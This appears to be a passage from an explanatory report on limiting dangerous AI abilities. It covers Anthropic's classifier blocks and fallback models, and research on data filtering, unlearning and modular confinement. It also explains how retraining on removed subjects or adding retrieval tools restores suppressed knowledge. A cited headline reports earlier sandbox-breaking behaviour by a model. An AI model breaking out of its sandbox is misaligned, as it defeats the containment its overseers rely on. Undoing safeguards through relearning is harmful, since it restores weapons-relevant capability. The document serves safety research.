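Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes Anthropic's Fable 5.1 release, which had looser blocks and lower costs for some users, as a response to customer concerns. Competition may have pushed Google in the same direction. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) carries a Reuters report that Google released Argon, after months of delays, to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic.

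### Fable 5.2 and the remaining blocks

Anthropic loosened the blocks again with Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early tests, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. The company says the safeguards are as strong as before. If each reduction applied to the same mix of requests, cybersecurity blocks would have fallen by about 84% since August (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) and biology blocks by about 91% since June (1 − 0.15 × 0.6).

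The remaining blocks still cover penetration testing, exploits and most biology research. Access to Mythos has become easier, however. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announces expanded programmes through which security and biology organisations can apply. Large business customers can also get part of its value without applying, by using Claude Security, in which Mythos scans their code for weaknesses and helps them track the repairs. They get the model's findings but can't direct it at someone else's system.

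Switching to a fallback model may now make very little difference for everyday work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judges that Fable 5.2 isn't appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks. However, Pogorelec reports that Fable's blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8 and its blocked biology requests to Opus 5, rather than to Opus 5.5.

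The unblocked model keeps improving. In a test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. An engineer at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in Mozilla's searches for bugs. Fable's users meet far fewer blocks than they did in June, but until Anthropic upgrades the fallback models, a specialist who is blocked loses more capability with each new version.

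## Whether one ability can be removed from an AI without harming the rest

The classifiers around Fable stop some requests, but the model behind them still has the blocked abilities, and false alarms interrupt unrelated work. A developer could avoid both problems with a model that lacked those abilities. Limiting one ability is easy with a robot arm, because its speed is a single number and lowering it leaves the arm's reach and grip unchanged.

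An AI's abilities are harder to separate because it learns them together. A language model is a network with millions or billions of parameters, numbers that training adjusts slightly each time the model predicts the next word of a text. Training on an article about vaccines improves the model's predictions about grammar, statistics and chemistry as well as virology. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that an early model, GPT-2, learned basic French even though it saw only occasional French phrases in English documents.

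Some abilities may emerge without dedicated training. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, on security tasks, and its hacking skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. If so, Anthropic could not have prevented them without giving up some of that training. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) disputes this account and suggests that explicit security training may have produced the skills, in which case a developer could leave that training out.

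The same knowledge can serve good and bad ends. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues note in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with that needed to make biological weapons. They write that clean separation may be impossible by any method where the overlap is large.

### Leaving material out of the training data

The most direct method is to delete the dangerous text before training starts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for biological threats, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their filter had two stages:

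1. A program searched every document for technical terms such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents passed without further checks.
2. A small AI model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the rest and rejected those on dangerous topics.

The two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. A stricter version skipped the second stage and deleted everything the word search had flagged, about one document in twelve.

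O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on biology questions that are harmless in themselves but related to weapons. The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. On a harder version, which did not let the models compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than guessing. The researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. However, their unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the standard test, so the filter had little knowledge to remove, and general tests may miss some of the harm from deleting so many training documents.

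Anthropic's own experiment removed much less. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained what they call medium-sized models. The score on a test of weapons-related knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of what the model had learned beyond guessing:

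(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

Scores on prose, code, mathematics and general knowledge did not fall significantly. Chen and colleagues could have removed more with a stricter filter, but performance in ordinary chemistry and biology would have dropped first.

Rathi and Radford reduced this side effect by deleting individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They chose to remove medical knowledge because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. The largest filtered model scored close to chance on questions from two medical exams. It did slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology and no worse in other subjects. It predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Deleting whole documents weakened this ability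 far less, to the level of an ordinary model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation.

A model without medical knowledge may still try to answer medical questions. One of the filtered models wrote that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Such a model still needs training to refuse. Rathi and Radford found that after they removed individual words from the training data, the model learned to refuse medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same refusal training, and it continued to answer other questions. When they removed whole documents instead, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

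Anyone who downloads an openly released model can change it and undo its safeguards. Researchers therefore test how lasting a removal is by retraining the model on the missing subject and measuring how quickly the ability returns. The models in *Deep Ignorance* still resisted relearning after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of such text, whereas earlier safeguards typically failed within several hundred steps. Chen and colleagues did not run this test.

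Rathi and Radford found that filtering training data became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that much larger models could learn a dangerous ability from the few examples the filter misses. Their best filter disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of words, and small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective.

### Removing knowledge after training

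Unlearning starts from a finished model, whereas filtering requires a developer to decide what to remove before training. The developer collects one set of texts on the unwanted subject and another on subjects to keep, then trains the model further to disrupt its handling of the first set while preserving its handling of the second. One method, RMU, pushes the network's internal activity on unwanted subjects towards a random pattern. Another, MaxEnt, trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word in texts on those subjects.

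The immediate results can be as good as those of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues applied a related method called circuit breaking to their 6.9-billion-parameter model. Circuit breaking lowered the model's scores on multiple-choice questions about threat-related biology more than filtering did, and had a similarly small effect on its general abilities.

But the removal didn't last. Circuit breaking quickly lost its effect even when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The same retraining left the filtered models' scores unchanged. A company that adapted a circuit-broken model to its own documents could therefore restore the dangerous knowledge by accident. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that, at 254 million parameters, a model treated with RMU regained its knowledge of biology within 13 million tokens of biology text,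 while models trained on filtered data needed 85 to 92 million. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, relearning medicine took 13 times as much text after word-level filtering as after RMU.

This is probably because unlearning mostly suppresses knowledge and leaves it in the network. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) proposes distilling the model into a new one after unlearning. The new model never receives the suppressed knowledge, so it takes much longer to relearn it. However, it also inherits any damage that unlearning did to other abilities. In one comparison of unlearning methods, RMU left 62% accuracy on the tasks to keep and 6.8% on the tasks to remove, while MaxEnt left 80% and 1.3%. Distillation also requires training another model, which gives up much of the saving that made unlearning attractive. O'Brien and colleagues note that the distillation experiments used models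 of at most 500 million parameters.

### Confining an ability to a part that can be switched off

A third approach lets the model learn the dangerous subject but controls where in the network the knowledge ends up. Shilov and colleagues trained their 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to confine biology to a small part of it:

1. They reserved a small fraction of each layer for biology.
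2. When the model read an article labelled as biology, training changed only the reserved part.
3. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it.
4. The remaining articles, which might contain some unlabelled biology, trained the whole network.
5. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

This method removed more biology knowledge than data filtering did at any given level of general ability. It needed 5% to 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general ability. The removal lasted as long as a strict filter's, with biology knowledge returning after 92 million tokens of further training.

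The method also tolerates labelling errors. Once the reserved part specialises in a subject, it absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject. In a test with English and Spanish stories, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. The rest of the network learned only as much Spanish from that text as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million tokens.

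Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once with a method called GRAM, which adds one small module for each restricted subject that the developer can switch on or off separately. Their main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Four modules allow 16 combinations, so one model could give a virologist and a security firm different abilities. GRAM and filtering produced roughly the same results on general text, on the subjects kept and on those removed.

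An earlier test compared all three approaches on children's stories, using a model of about 26 million parameters. A score of 0.8 means the model predicts a text as well as an ordinary model that has completed 80% of its training.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, one model per combination | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
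| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

Even a model trained on filtered text scored 0.78 on topics it had never seen, because a story about aliens uses mostly the same language as any other story. Filtering can remove only what a model cannot learn from the remaining text.

Another experiment measured how much the topics overlapped. When only the restricted topics' own modules learned from stories on those topics, the model scored 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on removed topics. When the shared network always learned from those stories too, the scores rose to 0.97 and 0.89. Training the shared network on the restricted stories improved the model's general ability but also left it with more of the unwanted knowledge.

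Specialised subjects separate better in larger models. As Roland and colleagues increased model size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap in virology ability widened between models with the virology module switched off and ordinary models of the same size. But the researchers add that larger models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. A cap that keeps a model a fixed distance behind an uncapped version may therefore still allow dangerous abilities once both are powerful enough.

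If GRAM worked in a product like Fable, most users could have the strongest general model without its virology module, and vetted biologists could use the same model with the module on. Fewer requests would fall back to a weaker model. A biologist without access would still lose the virology, however cleanly it was separated. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any production model and is unsure whether it ever will. The researchers also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

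### Whether autonomy can be removed too

All these experiments removed knowledge of a subject or a language, and autonomy may be harder to remove. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. They cite studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate.

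Autonomy resembles a tendency in this respect. It depends on planning, noticing mistakes and trying again, and a model can learn about these from recipes, bug reports or almost any account of people getting something done. No list of keywords would catch all that text, and a model trained without it would be much less useful. A developer could instead skip the later training in which a model practises long tasks. That would probably produce a worse agent, but if this practice also contributed to Mythos Preview's security skills, skipping it could weaken other abilities too.

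As with Bengio's Scientist AI, a user can also supply the missing autonomy from outside, with a simple program that carries out each answer and asks for the next step. A limit on the model therefore need not limit the whole system, whose success depends largely on how good the answers are. If each step is right with probability *p* and nobody corrects mistakes, the chance of completing *n* steps is

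chance of success = *p*ⁿ

A system that is 98% accurate per step completes a 50-step task 36% of the time. At 99.8% accuracy, it succeeds 90% of the time. So even a company that sells only a question-answering model makes a better agent possible every time it improves the model's answers.

O'Brien and colleagues found the same gap between model and system when they tested knowledge. They wrote 1,000 questions about threat-related biology and gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer to each. The models did well although they had never learned the facts, so a search tool could restore much of what filtering had removed. Circuit breaking is easy to undo, but it stopped the models from using the passages, which is a reason to combine it with filtering. The researchers point out that where the information is easy to find, a person could search for it directly, so the model would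 add little danger.

Supporters of non-agentic AI can point to Aguirre's idea of a model that avoids questions about what to do. They can also reply that a predictor without goals would still be safer inside a loop than an agent with its own goals, because the system's only aims would be the user's. That would help against an AI that deceives its owner, but not against an owner who wants to do harm.

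A company that runs the model on its own computers can also limit the loop itself, by refusing to connect the model to tools or by requiring approval after a set number of steps. But a customer can still copy the model's answers into another program. A fair test of a non-agentic design would therefore put the model in a well-built loop and measure how much of an agent's work the combination completes.

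### What a cheap and durable cap would look like

A cap that preserves most of a system's value would do little harm to the tasks around the one it removes. The 5% to 6% of extra computation in Shilov and colleagues' experiment would be small enough if it held for large models. At the fivefold yearly growth in training computation that Epoch AI estimates, developers would make up 6% in about two weeks (log 1.06 / log 5 ≈ 0.036 years). The larger loss would usually be the removed ability itself, so such a cap would also need a way to restore it for people with a good use for it. The cap would also have to spare neighbouring subjects such as ordinary biology, where an average over many tests can hide a serious loss.

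A durable cap would make restoring the ability about as hard as teaching it to a model that had never learned it. In small models, filtering and confinement came close to this, but unlearning alone did not. O'Brien and colleagues consider even their 300 million tokens of retraining modest, and expect the main obstacle to be finding good text. Building the collection of harmless stand-in material and its tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble. But once one person has restored the ability in a downloadable model, others can copy the result with almost no effort. Customers of a hosted model cannot retrain it without the company's help, so a less durable removal may be enough there.

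The cap would also have to work when customers give the model documents, search tools and programs that act on its answers. For example, a model that fails a biology exam from memory may pass it with a search engine. A developer should therefore test the full-size model together with these additions, after all later training is finished.
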